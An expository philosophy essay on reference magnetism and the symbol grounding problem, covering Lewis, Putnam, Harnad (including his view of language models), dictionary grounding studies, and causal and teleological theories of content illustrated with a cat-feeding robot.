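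Chalmers leaves a smaller role for naturalness, in cases where speakers' dispositions don't settle what a word refers to. Saul Kripke imagined a function, quaddition, that gives the same results as addition for ordinary numbers but gives 5 for some larger ones. If those larger numbers are too large for anyone ever to add, then nothing anyone is disposed to say shows that "plus" refers to addition rather than quaddition. It might still refer to addition because addition is the more natural function. Chalmers calls this a brief sketch that would need an enormous amount of further work.

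### Does naturalness fix the quantifiers?

Lewis's proposal covers words that stand for classes and relations. In *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, Sud asks whether it also fixes the meaning of "there is", which logicians write as ∃.

Sud credits one difficulty to Williams. The downward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem lets us cut an uncountable domain down to a countable one while keeping the truth value of every sentence. Suppose we shrink the domain this way but let each predicate keep its usual class, so that "real number" still stands for all the real numbers, including those outside the domain. Only the range of ∃ has changed, and the referents of the predicates are as natural as before, so their naturalness gives us no reason to reject the new interpretation. A defender of Lewis might reply that an arbitrary domain should also count against an interpretation.

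Sud's own construction does not involve the domain. Suppose our language cannot express some fact, just as a language without words for knowledge could not express the fact that somebody knows that grass is green. Then none of our predicates expresses the condition that a thing meets exactly when this fact obtains.

Combining "there is" with a condition normally gives the claim that something meets that condition. Sud describes a deviant meaning for "there is" that works normally with every condition except the inexpressible one, with which it gives the claim that monkeys fly. Because we can't express that condition, every sentence we can write has the same truth conditions on both meanings, and every predicate keeps its referent. Sud concludes that anyone who uses natural properties to fix reference should also accept, as the philosopher Theodore Sider does, that some meanings for logical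 words are more natural than others.

One could reply that "there is" has no meaning beyond the inferences we draw with it, and that those inferences stay the same. Sud's other result is meant to avoid this reply by changing a predicate as well. It takes a predicate that could not apply to anything, such as "is not identical to itself", and reinterprets it to express a perfectly natural property that nothing in the actual world has. Changes to the logical words then compensate for the difference. This result is less alarming than Putnam's cats and cherries because all the other predicates keep their usual meanings, so "cat" still refers to cats.

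### Speaking one's own language

van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, a paper with the same title as Lewis's, thinks that we can escape the puzzle without natural properties or any other metaphysical constraint. He looks closely at a lecture from 1976 in which Putnam told his audience to pick a model and map its members one to one onto the pieces of the world. If the model and the world are the same size, such mappings exist, but it does not follow that anybody can pick one. For example, there are many ways to assign coordinates to the points of a perfect sphere. We cannot single one out, because no point differs from the others in a way that would let us call it the north pole. On the Earth we can, because we have other ways to describe particular places.

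To pick out an interpretation of our own language, we have to describe the things it assigns to our words, so we cannot identify any interpretation unless we can describe things in the world. But if we can do that, we can also tell right interpretations from wrong ones. For example, anyone who can use the word "cat" can say that an interpretation is wrong if it assigns cherries to "cat".

Putnam's defenders could say only that some interpretation makes the ideal theory true, without saying that we pick one. Van Fraassen agrees that such an interpretation exists but denies that this makes the theory true. When we call a sentence of our own language true, we do not mean that it is true under some interpretation or other. If there are no ferrons, a theory that says in our language that ferrons exist is false, even though we could make its sentences true by interpreting "ferron" as referring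 to atoms in the Moon.

He calls "'Cat' refers to cats" a pragmatic tautology. English speakers cannot sensibly deny it, just as they cannot sensibly say that it is snowing in Peking and that they don't believe it, although both may be true. But it is not a necessary truth, because English might have developed so that "cat" referred to gnats. A Dutch speaker learning English can ask, in Dutch, whether "cat" is a word for cats, and will need evidence to find out. If we translate the question into English, no English speaker who understands it can answer "no".

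Putnam also came to treat "'cat' refers to cats" as trivial, but he thought we first had to explain understanding through verification. Van Fraassen asks only that we keep using our language while we talk about it.

Van Fraassen also rejects the question that led Lewis to natural properties: if new words get their referents from descriptions in older words, where did the old language get its referents? He replies that a good account of how new words get referents should work at every stage of history, including the earliest, and would leave no further question about the whole language. This is fair, but Lewis's detective cannot provide such an account, because the first speakers had no older words for their descriptions. Van Fraassen leaves it to empirical science to find out how languages grow.

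His reply works against someone who doubts, in English, whether "cat" refers to cats. It does not explain why the word refers to cats rather than gnats. As he says himself, it also does not help anthropologists who have only recordings of an unfamiliar language, since they cannot use its words to say what those words refer to. A visitor who finds the housemates' height chart and wonders who "a" is has the same difficulty, and must ask the housemates or watch what they do.

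## What is the symbol grounding problem?

Suppose the visitor asks, and the housemates explain that "a" refers to Ann, "b" to Bob, "c" to Cal and R to the taller-than relation. Later they let a computer program keep the chart. Someone types in Rab and Rbc, and the program adds Rac by the same rules the clerk followed. The new entry is about Ann and Cal because the housemates read it that way.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the interpretation of such a system could be intrinsic to the system rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". We can know what "a" refers to on the chart and still ask whether it means anything to the program.

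### Symbols that somebody could interpret

Harnad defined a symbol system in eight parts. It has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules for manipulating them. The rules are themselves made of tokens, and they combine and recombine tokens based only on their shapes. Some tokens are atomic and others are strings of atomic ones. The whole system is semantically interpretable, which means that someone could systematically assign meanings to its parts.

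A thermostat is not a symbol system. We can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but nothing inside it encodes that rule in tokens that could be recombined into other rules.

The interpretation condition requires only that an interpretation be possible. The program with the height chart meets it in more than one way, since we can read its strings as about heights or about the numbers 9, 4 and 1. So a system can satisfy the whole definition without its symbols meaning anything to it.

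### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

Harnad's first example is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined a program that answers written Chinese so well that nobody can tell its replies from a Chinese speaker's, even over a lifetime of testing. Some researchers thought that a computer running such a program would understand Chinese. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing the program's work himself by receiving strings of Chinese characters, manipulating them by shape according to the rules, and handing back other strings. He would not understand Chinese by doing this, so he concluded that the computer would not either. Harnad compared the symbols in the computer to the words in a book, which have meaning because readers give it to them.

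What is true of Searle in the room may not be true of a computer. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, notes that even if the person in the room does not understand Chinese, the whole system of person, rule books and inputs might. He still thinks the example is useful because it leaves us to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

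Harnad's example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, and it has two versions. In the first, you have to learn Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone. You look up one string of characters and find others, look those up and find more, and never learn what any of them means. Harnad thought this was difficult but perhaps not impossible, because people have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes. They could do so because they already had a first language and knew a lot about the world.

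In the second version, you have to learn Chinese as your first language from the same dictionary, without another language to compare it to or any knowledge of what people tend to write about. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind would face the same task. Lewis had made a similar objection to explaining English by translating it into Markerese.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle's criticism covers neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad's original problem concerns only symbolic programs. Unlike Searle, Harnad believed that the problem could be solved and that neural networks could be part of the solution.

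### From horses to zebras

Defenders of symbolic models usually replied that symbols get their meaning when somebody connects the system to the world "in the right way", for example by attaching a camera. Harnad thought this understated the difficulty. A camera supplies images, but the system still has to pick out the horses in them. He proposed building up from the senses to symbols, starting with two abilities. Discrimination is telling whether two things are the same and, if not, how different they are. Identification is recognising what kind of thing something is.

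1. When a person looks at a horse, it casts a shape on the retina, and the brain forms an internal copy of that shape. Harnad called this an iconic representation. By superimposing two such copies and measuring the mismatch, the person can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are, without knowing that either is a horse.
2. Iconic representations are not enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The shapes cast by horses shade into those cast by mules and donkeys. The person needs a detector that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from the things they might be confused with. Harnad called its output a categorical representation. Some detectors may be innate, but people must learn most of them, and Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this by adjusting itself whenever it received feedback on a wrong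 answer.
3. The person attaches the name "horse" to the output of this detector, and the name "stripes" to the output of another.
4. The person can now learn a new word from a description made of the old ones: a zebra is a horse with stripes. Somebody who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one at first sight.

Harnad did not think the first three steps were enough for meaning. An iconic representation no more means a horse than a photograph does, and a name produced whenever a horse appears is only a reliable response. Names begin to work as symbols when the system can combine them into descriptions. "Zebra" then inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", which connect it to the detectors. Grounding here is a connection between a symbol and the world that does not depend on an outside reader or on other symbols alone.

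Harnad proposed two tests for whether a system's symbols have intrinsic meaning. The system must meet the eight-part definition and be able to discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to. If it passed both, he held, its own behaviour would fix the interpretation of its symbols. This assumes that being able to detect horses settles what "horse" refers to, which is a separate question. Harnad also admitted that passing both tests would not guarantee that a system had subjective meaning, the kind a person experiences when understanding a word.

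### How many words need grounding?

If "zebra" can inherit its grounding, a speaker does not need a separate detector for every word. Harnad and his colleagues used dictionaries to find out how few words would be enough. Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008), in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, set out the method with an invented dictionary of 15 words:

| Word | Definition | Word | Definition |
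|---|---|---|---|
| apple | red fruit | light | not dark |
| bad | not good | not | not |
| banana | yellow fruit | or | or |
| color | dark or light | red | dark color |
| dark | not light | thing | thing |
| eatable | good | tomato | red fruit |
| fruit | eatable thing | yellow | light color |
| good | not bad | | |

They assumed that a reader can learn a word from its definition only by already knowing every word in the definition. Suppose the reader knows "bad", "light", "not", "or" and "thing". The reader can then learn "dark" and "good", followed by "color" and "eatable", then "fruit", "red" and "yellow", and finally "apple", "banana" and "tomato". Five words are the minimum because the definitions contain five separate circles, and the reader must already know at least one word from each: "not", "or" and "thing" are each defined by themselves, "dark" and "light" depend on each other,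 and so do "good" and "bad".

The same reasoning works for any dictionary. A set of known words is enough to learn the rest if and only if it includes a word from every circle of definitions. If the reader knows no word in some circle, they can't learn any of them, because each is defined using another word in the circle. If they know a word in every circle, we can start from any unknown word, move to an unknown word in its definition, and keep going in the same way. We can never return to an earlier word, because that would complete a circle of unknown words. Since the dictionary is finite, we must eventually reach a word whose definition contains only known words. The reader can learn that word, then repeat the process until they know every word.

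In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) applied the method to four English dictionaries. They treated each dictionary as a network with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They removed words that no remaining definition used until no such words were left, and called the remaining words the kernel. They then searched the kernel for a MinSet, a smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others.

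| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

Each MinSet is at most about 1.5 per cent of its dictionary. A dictionary has one kernel but a huge number of MinSets, just as we could replace "bad" with "good" in the small example. MinSets are also very hard to compute, so for the two larger dictionaries the researchers settled for sets that were nearly as small as possible.

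The figures depend on several simplifications. The researchers used only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech, left out words like "if" and "the", whose role is mainly grammatical, and ignored word order in definitions. A reader who knew the 373 words would also need to know English grammar and have definitions good enough to recognise the things they describe. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues therefore said that one MinSet would be enough in principle, though not necessarily in practice, and expected people to keep learning words through both definitions and experience.

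They also found that kernel words were on average more frequent and learned at a younger age than the other words in the dictionary, as we would expect if people learn them first and build on them. But the same pattern might arise because lexicographers try to explain rare words with familiar ones. The Longman and Cambridge editors aimed to write all their definitions using a list of about 2,000 words, although they did not always keep to it.

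Most of the kernel is a tightly connected core in which every word leads to every other through definitions. Core words were learned earliest, but they were about as concrete as words outside the kernel. The more concrete words were in small groups around the core. This only partly fits the expectation that the most basic words refer to things people can see and touch.

In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) later tried to deal with words that have several meanings by converting definitions from eight English dictionaries into diagrams of meaning that label each sense of a word differently. The resulting kernels were larger, though the conversion also lost more definitions than the older method. As they reduced these networks, the remaining concepts became more abstract and were ones people had learned at a younger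 age. This trend was not obvious in the ordinary dictionary networks.

These studies do not explain how anybody grounds a word. Blondin Massé and colleagues assumed that readers already know some words, and asked how much more they could learn from definitions. The networks show that readers must learn some words outside the dictionary, but they cannot show whether readers learn those words through the senses.

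### Harnad on language models

In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad applied the argument to language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. He wrote the paper as a dialogue with one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.

Harnad explained his position with a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms, some edible and some poisonous. The castaway can learn to tell them apart by trial and error. Someone who knows the difference could instead describe the edible ones, but this would help only if the castaway already knew what the words in the description referred to. Harnad called the first way direct grounding and the second indirect grounding. Indirect grounding has to start from some words that the learner grounded directly.

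In Harnad's view, GPT-4 has no direct grounding because it has no senses and cannot act on things, and without direct grounding it cannot have indirect grounding. It could describe the edible mushrooms to the castaway, who would learn from the description, but the words would mean nothing to GPT-4. He compared it to a dictionary, whose words depend on the grounding of the lexicographers who wrote it. GPT-4's words are likewise "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote the text it learned from. To be grounded, a system would need to do everything a person can do with objects as well as with words, a requirement he calls the robotic version of the Turing Test.

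This extends his 1990 argument. He held then that neural networks are not symbol systems. Language models are neural networks, so his conclusion about GPT-4 depends on its lack of senses, not on the eight-part definition of a symbol system. Other philosophers dispute the conclusion, partly because they think words can get their reference from the people who used them earlier.

### Is self-grounding provably impossible?

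Harnad argued by example that a learner cannot get from words alone to what they mean. Liu (2025) tried to prove this as a theorem in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*. The framework has a set of symbols, a function that maps each symbol to the symbols in its definition, and a set G of symbols whose grounding comes from outside. The closure of a symbol contains the symbol itself, the symbols in its definition, the symbols in their definitions, and so on. A symbol is groundable if its closure includes at least one member of G. In a purely symbolic system, G is empty.

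It follows that nothing in a purely symbolic system is groundable, because no closure can include a member of an empty set. This first step in Liu's proof only unpacks the definitions. Someone who thinks symbols can get meaning from their relations to one another would reject the definition of "groundable" and would find no reason in the proof to accept it.

The theorem itself is meant to be stronger. It concerns systems that can express arithmetic and so, by a technique of Kurt Gödel's, can describe their own sentences. According to Liu, no purely symbolic system of this kind can determine completely and consistently which of its sentences are groundable. The proof uses a sentence P for which the system can prove that P holds if and only if P is not groundable. Liu considers two cases:

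- Suppose P is groundable. Then the system proves ¬P. Liu objects that a consistent system cannot prove the negation of a true, groundable sentence. But P would be false in this case, and nothing in the definitions prevents a false sentence from being groundable.
- Suppose P is not groundable. Then the system proves P. Liu calls this a "rupture" between proof and meaning, since the system has proved a sentence that is meaningless by its own definitions. But when G is empty, this is true of everything the system proves, including 0 = 0.

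So neither case leads to a contradiction. Tarski's sentence "this sentence is not true" does lead to one, because of equivalences like the one about snow. No similar rule connects whether a sentence is groundable with whether it is true.

A purely symbolic system can determine which of its sentences are groundable, since the answer is always "none". If we define membership of G by a condition that nothing meets, such as not being identical to itself, the system can prove in a few lines that no sentence belongs to G. This answer is complete and consistent, so the theorem is false as stated. Only its first step remains, and that was already in the definitions.

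Liu also argues that no finite G is enough and that no algorithm could carry out grounding. These arguments again depend on the first case. Suppose G contains the sign ¬, and we count the signs in a sentence as part of its definition. If P contains ¬, then P is groundable, and the system can consistently prove ¬P.

Liu's definition also makes grounding too easy once G has any members. Suppose a reader of the 15-word dictionary knows only "not". By Liu's definition, 12 other words are groundable, including "banana", because their definitions eventually lead back to "not". By the rule of Blondin Massé and colleagues, the reader could not learn any of them.

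*An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2025) restates the impossibility result in terms of data compression. It represents a world as a string of data and counts a system as "grounding" that world if it can describe the string in a shorter form. Most long strings are random and cannot be shortened, so no system can ground most worlds in this sense. This differs from the usual meaning of grounding, because a file-compression program would "ground" a string of a million zeros whether or not the zeros stood for anything.

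### No meanings from outside

Whether or not Liu's theorem holds, a solution to Harnad's problem should not rely on meanings that somebody has supplied in advance. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi made this a strict requirement, the zero semantical commitment condition. A machine must not start with any meanings, and nobody may supply it with them. It may have its own sensors, motors and computing abilities, provided these contain no meanings either. Taddeo and Floridi used the condition to judge eight proposals from the previous fifteen years.

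Taddeo and Floridi started with Harnad's proposal and imagined a machine called PERC, which has a camera and neural networks and has to form the category "quadruped animal". A network can learn this category from examples with feedback, but then a person has chosen the examples and decided which answers are right. Other networks look for patterns without feedback, but Taddeo and Floridi argued that these still need built-in biases and a person to check whether the patterns make sense. They concluded that in both cases the category comes from outside the machine.

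They made the same complaint about a simulation that Harnad later built with Angelo Cangelosi and others, because a trainer gave its network the right answers. The network received images of circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles on a simulated retina of 49 units. It learned to sort the shapes, then to name them, and then to combine those names with new words, as in "square is symmetric". The new words inherited their grounding from the old ones, as "zebra" does from "horse".

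The other proposals failed for similar reasons. Ron Sun's program learned which actions achieved its goals, but the programmer had set the goals and the rewards. Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn simulated eight learners who acquired words from a teacher, but the teacher knew the whole vocabulary from the start. Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen described machines that recorded their distance from other objects over time and grouped similar curves, so chases fell into one group and escapes into another. Taddeo and Floridi objected that the programmers had provided the coordinate system.

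They concluded that all eight proposals violated the condition and that the problem was still unsolved, though they acknowledged that the machines might work well in practice.

The objection to Billard and Dautenhahn is one of the stronger ones, because their teacher clearly has the vocabulary that the learners are supposed to acquire. The objection to a system of coordinates is weaker, since such a system looks more like the computing abilities that the condition allows. Taddeo and Floridi also list "educational" resources among the permitted ones, so it is hard to see why feedback from a trainer should always be forbidden.

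The condition also concerns where a meaning came from, whereas Harnad asked whose meaning it is. A parent who already knows both words may correct a child who calls a donkey a horse. The child's category then comes partly from the parent, but once the child can pick out horses alone, the word no longer depends on the parent's interpretation. If a trainer's corrections meant that a word's meaning was not the user's own, the meanings of most people's words would not be their own either.

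### One name for several problems

In a paper finished in 2013, Müller argued that the zero commitment condition is impossible to meet. A symbol can have meaning for a system only if it can be used rightly or wrongly, and he thinks this requires the system to have goals. But Taddeo and Floridi treat goals, whether built in or supplied by a programmer, as a way of bringing in meaning, which the condition forbids.

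Müller examined Taddeo and Floridi's own later solution, in which a machine's symbols get their first meanings from the internal states that go with its actions. One example is a simple robot that follows a wall. Floridi says the robot meets their condition, that no meaning be built in or supplied from outside, because it has no goals. Müller replies that a sunflower also responds to its surroundings when it turns towards the sun, and nobody thinks it has symbols. If the robot has no goals, nothing it does counts as success, and it is hard to see why any of its states should mean something.

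At the other extreme, the roboticist Luc Steels announced in 2008 that researchers had solved the symbol grounding problem. He described robots with bodies and sensors that use symbols to communicate about the world, with no human help once the experiment starts. Müller was not convinced, because people had decided what counted as successful communication. He compared the robots to a model of lactation, which does not produce milk.

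He thought that researchers were disagreeing partly because they were trying to do different things under one name:

- to find grounded symbols for a theory on which all thinking is computation with symbols;
- to build a system that produces meaningful symbols without any goals;
- to find the settings that make a machine link words to the right types of object;
- to explain how a species came to use meaningful symbols;
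- to build a system that has meaning out of a computer with sensors and motors.

Müller thought only the last two could be solved, and not by philosophers. He considered the second, which is the task Taddeo and Floridi set, hopeless.

Müller also divided the grounding problem into an easy and a hard problem, following the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between explaining what conscious beings can do and explaining why they have experiences. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what people can do with meaningful symbols. The hard problem is to explain how anything physical gives rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding. Müller recommended working on the easy problem. Harnad's two tests also address the easy problem, since they check a system's structure and behaviour. Harnad had conceded from the start that passing them would not guarantee subjective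 meaning.

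## Does grounding a symbol settle what it refers to?

Putnam raised a version of the symbol grounding problem in *Models and Reality*, ten years before Harnad named it. Many psychologists were then modelling the brain as a computer that calculates in its own formal language, called mentalese. Putnam pointed out that if the brain uses mentalese to describe the world, the predicates of mentalese must stand for sets of things outside the brain, such as the set of cats. But on the theory he was examining, the brain understands mentalese simply by running a program for using it, and a program deals only with what is inside the computer. Putnam asked how sets of external things "ever come into the picture at all".

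He also considered the case where the brain's observations, as well as its beliefs, limit how we can interpret mentalese. By his argument about ideal theories, many interpretations would still meet those limits, and no predicate would stand for one definite set.

A visitor who doesn't know who "a" refers to on the height chart can ask the housemates, but no one reads mentalese, so there is no one to ask what its symbols mean. If the symbols in a housemate's brain needed a reader to give them meaning, the symbols in that reader's brain would need another reader, and so on without end.

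### Too many interpretations, or none of its own

Putnam worried mainly that too many interpretations fit the symbols, while Harnad worried that none of them belongs to the system that uses the symbols. Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, accused two critics of confusing these worries by taking the grounding problem to be that an outsider could always reinterpret a system's basic symbols. He replied that a system could be ungrounded even if its symbols had only one possible interpretation and somebody could prove it, because the interpretation would still come from the reader's mind. The height-chart program is in roughly this position, since the housemates have no doubt what "a" refers to.

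A solution to Harnad's problem can likewise leave Putnam's open. Harnad said that the goal of grounding was to make symbols less dependent on an outside interpreter, not to guarantee a unique interpretation. A suitable robot would still pick out cats when it produced the symbol CAT, even if nobody read the symbol that way. In 1990 he had made a stronger claim, that the behaviour of a system which passed his two tests would fix the interpretation of its symbols. But a robot that responds to cats is also connected to many other things, and we need a reason to call cats the referent.

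### A robot that feeds cats

Suppose a woman buys a robot to feed her cats. A camera sends images to a neural network, which the makers trained to write the token Q in the robot's memory when a cat comes into view. Whenever Q appears, the robot puts out a bowl of food. Nobody looks at the memory. The network is reliable by day, but at dusk it also writes Q when a fox walks past.

Harnad would not credit this robot with meaning. He dismissed a device that only names what it senses as a "static sensory classifying device", and he was only betting that a robot would have a mind even if it passed his robotic Turing Test. But Q's connection to the world does not depend on a reader, so we can ask whether that connection gives Q a definite referent.

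The connection rules out some of the stranger interpretations. Cherries never cause the network to write Q, so if a referent has to be among a symbol's causes, Q does not refer to cherries. This still leaves at least four candidates. The table shows whether the robot would be right each time if it wrote Q on three occasions. The stuffed cat has a real cat's skin.

| If Q refers to | Live cat at noon | Fox at dusk | Stuffed cat at noon |
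|---|---|---|---|
| cats | right | wrong | wrong |
| cats, and foxes at dusk | right | right | wrong |
| the outer surfaces of cats | right | wrong | right |
| a type of pattern on the camera's sensor | right | right | right |

The robot does the same thing in every row. The rows differ only over which of its actions are mistakes.

If Q refers to whatever causes the network to write it, then it refers to foxes at dusk as well as cats, and the robot made no mistake when it fed the fox. Q would also refer to anything else that ever triggers it, so the robot could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because "cat or fox at dusk" is a disjunction, a phrase joined by "or". People do mistake foxes for cats, so a theory that makes misidentification impossible must be false.

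We also have to decide which link in the causal chain Q refers to. A cat reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the sensor, the pattern sets off activity in the network, and the network writes Q. The cat, the light, the pattern and the activity are all causes of Q. We cannot choose the cat on the grounds that it comes first, because the cat has causes too, including its parents.

Choosing the right link still does not settle what Q refers to, because the animal that causes Q is a cat, a mammal and a pet. If Q refers to pets, the robot makes a mistake when it feeds a stray, but if Q refers to mammals, the robot is right to feed the fox. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether Q refers to the animal as a cat or as something else.

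Giving the robot more abilities would narrow down what Q could refer to. If it responded differently to strays, for instance, we would have less reason to think that Q referred to cats in general. But we could ask the same questions about each new symbol that guided its behaviour.

### Information and learning

Philosophers use the word "content" for what an internal state is about. A theory of content has to explain how a state comes to be about something, and it can use only relations that do not already involve meaning, such as causal and historical ones. Otherwise the explanation would be circular.

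In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske based his theory on how one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire. By his definition, a signal carries the information that a cat is present only if, given the signal and the background conditions, it is certain that one is. Q does not carry this information at dusk, when the animal might be a fox. If content were simply information, then at dusk Q could not be about cats, and feeding the fox would not be a mistake.

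Dretske's solution was to separate learning from later use. During training, the makers correct the network until it writes Q only for cats. Q carries information about cats during this period, and that fixes its content. If the network later writes Q for a fox, it makes an error, because the content is already fixed.

Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, the paper Harnad was answering, explained why this does not work. Their example was a person who sees a pattern of shadows at night and takes it for somebody. A learner gets only a finite set of examples, which fits many different concepts. Examples of people seen in good light fit "person", but they also fit "person or pattern of shadows" and "person not in camouflage". To find out which concept the learner has acquired, we have to ask how they would respond to new cases. But by this test, someone who would take the shadows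 for a person has learned the wrong concept, such as "person or pattern of shadows".

The robot is in the same position. Suppose its makers trained it only by day. If a fox had walked past at dusk on the last day of training, the network would have written Q. So it had already learned to respond to cats or to foxes at dusk, and by Dretske's account, feeding the fox would not be a mistake.

Following Jerry Fodor, Christiansen and Chater argue that we can't ignore the training period and say that a symbol refers to whatever triggers it in good conditions, because we would first have to know what the symbol refers to in order to say which conditions are good. Daylight is good for detecting cats, and in daylight the network writes Q only for them. But if Q refers to both cats and foxes seen at dusk, daylight is a poor condition, because foxes at dusk cannot appear then.

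### Mistakes that depend on successes

In Fodor's own theory, mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct ones, but not the other way round. The theory therefore does not need a training period or good conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, he published it in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Foxes, for example, trigger Q only because they look like cats in poor light. If the makers retrained the network so that cats no longer triggered Q, foxes would stop triggering it too. But if they fitted a better night camera, foxes would stop triggering Q and cats would continue to. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence and proposed that a symbol refers to the things on which its other causes depend.

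Fodor's test is a clever answer to the disjunction problem and gives the result we wanted, but it is less convincing about which part of the causal chain Q refers to. Cats trigger Q only by producing certain patterns on the sensor. If those patterns stopped triggering Q, cats would stop triggering it too. But if the neighbour dressed all her cats in bright coats that hid their shape, the cats would no longer produce the patterns, and the patterns would still trigger Q. The link from cats to Q therefore depends on the link from patterns to Q, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's test Q refers to the patterns.

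Fodor replied that no particular pattern is essential. A cat produces one pattern from the front, another from the side and another when it is curled up, and if one of these stopped triggering the symbol, cats would still trigger it through the others. This is plausible for people, who can also recognise a cat by its miaow or learn from a friend that one is in the garden, but less plausible for the robot, which has one camera and a fixed network. The set of patterns that trigger Q is enormous but definite, and the link between cats and Q depends on that set.

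The coats also show that there is more than one way to break a causal link. They stop cats from triggering Q, but foxes at dusk still trigger it, so the mistake no longer seems to depend on correct use. Fodor has to explain, without assuming that Q is about cats, why retraining the network is a fair test and dressing the cats is not. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* finds a separate difficulty in what his theory assumes about the properties that trigger symbols. This assumption matters for the robot because its camera responds to an animal's shape and not directly to its being a cat.

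### What the detector is for

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why hearts persisted over many generations. A heart that stops pumping still has this function but fails to perform it. Millikan thought that internal states have functions in the same way, and that this explains how they can be wrong.

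The usual example, described in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026), is a frog catching a fly. The fly crosses the frog's field of view, cells in the frog's retina fire, and its tongue strikes. A frog that strikes at shadows or pellets goes hungry, so over many generations the frogs that reliably caught flies survived and reproduced. Millikan looked at the parts of the frog that use the retinal signal, the tongue and stomach, which can do their job of feeding the frog only if the signal occurs when food is present. When a pellet sets it off, the signal is false, even if frogs have always struck at pellets.

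The theory also gives a reason to choose one link in the causal chain over another. Patterns on the retina do not feed frogs, so they do not explain why frogs with this signal survived. Similarly, suppose the robot's makers tried thousands of networks and kept the ones that got cats fed. The makers chose these networks because cats got fed, not because of patterns on a sensor. Q would then have the function of occurring when a cat is present, and feeding the fox would be a mistake.

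But a history of selection can leave the function itself unclear. In the frog's pond, the flies were also small dark moving things and frog food, so a frog that struck at any one of these struck at all three. Fodor objected that natural selection cannot determine which of them the signal is about, because the same frogs succeed whichever description we use. Those who explain content by function disagree about the answer. Millikan emphasises what the user of the signal needs, which favours food, while Karen Neander argued that the signal is about small dark moving things, since those are what the frog's visual system detects.

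The robot has the same problem. If every cat in the trials was a pet, networks that got cats fed also got pets fed, and nothing in their history shows whether Q's function is to detect cats or pets. Millikan's theory handles foxes and sensor patterns well, but it helps much less when one animal belongs to several kinds.

Teaching could narrow the range of things a symbol might refer to. *The acquired language of thought hypothesis* (2007), which also criticizes theories based on causes and functions, holds that symbol grounding has an essential social element. On this view, children connect symbols to things partly by being taught how to interact with them. For example, a child who calls every pet a cat will soon be told that the word excludes rabbits but includes stray cats.

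An account based on function also raises Harnad's question again. The frog's signal got its function because frogs that missed flies went hungry, but the robot never goes hungry. Its makers chose the network because they wanted cats to be fed. Cojocariu objects that when people select a system by judging what it produces, the system gets its connection to the world from them. The objection is not conclusive, as the example of the child corrected by a parent showed. But it means a theory could correctly identify cats as the referent of Q without settling whether the meaning was the robot's or its makers'.

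### A new name for an old problem?

Christiansen and Chater argued that the symbol grounding problem was the philosophers' problem of reference under a new name. Philosophers usually divide a theory of meaning into two parts, one explaining how basic expressions refer to things and the other how the meanings of longer expressions depend on their parts. Harnad had divided his project the same way when he connected "horse" and "stripes" to detectors and then combined them to get "zebra". He was concerned with symbols inside a mind rather than words in a public language, but Christiansen and Chater did not think this mattered, because many philosophers already held that words get their meaning from the internal states of the people who use them.

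Harnad maintained that his problem was empirical, for scientists to solve by finding mechanisms that work. Christiansen and Chater answered that somebody could say the same about any philosophical problem. A scientist might claim to be interested only in a science of what is beautiful, not in the philosophy of beauty, but would soon run into the philosophical questions. Likewise, researchers who run experiments to discover what a particular brain state represents already assume some theory of what it takes to represent something.

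They also pointed out that programmers usually prepared the inputs to neural networks in advance. If a programmer codes a cat as 0110, we can decide that 0110 stands for something else, and the network's internal states will then be about that instead. Harnad agreed that these networks had only learned to match one set of symbols to another, and he proposed connecting the network to sensors. Nobody can change what the robot's camera records by reinterpreting a code, but we still have to ask whether Q refers to cats.

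Harnad answered the problem of error with an early version of his mushroom example. A forager who eats a mildly poisonous mushroom feels sick, and one who leaves an edible mushroom goes hungry. These consequences train the forager's internal networks. "You're wrong whenever you eat the wrong stuff," he wrote. He added that what the mushrooms really are is not at issue, and that psychologists only have to explain how people manage to sort and name things as they do.

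This gives a clear sense in which a forager can be wrong. But it works because foragers eat to stay alive, which makes it closer to Millikan's theory than to the idea that a symbol refers to whatever its detector responds to. It also leaves open what the forager's word refers to. Suppose only one species of mushroom in a valley is edible. The forager's word for it might refer to that species or to any mushroom that is safe to eat. Harnad expected that foragers who moved to a new valley would have to revise the features they relied on. If they find another safe species there, whether the old word already applied to it depends on what the word referred to before they moved, and the results of eating the new mushroom can't settle that.

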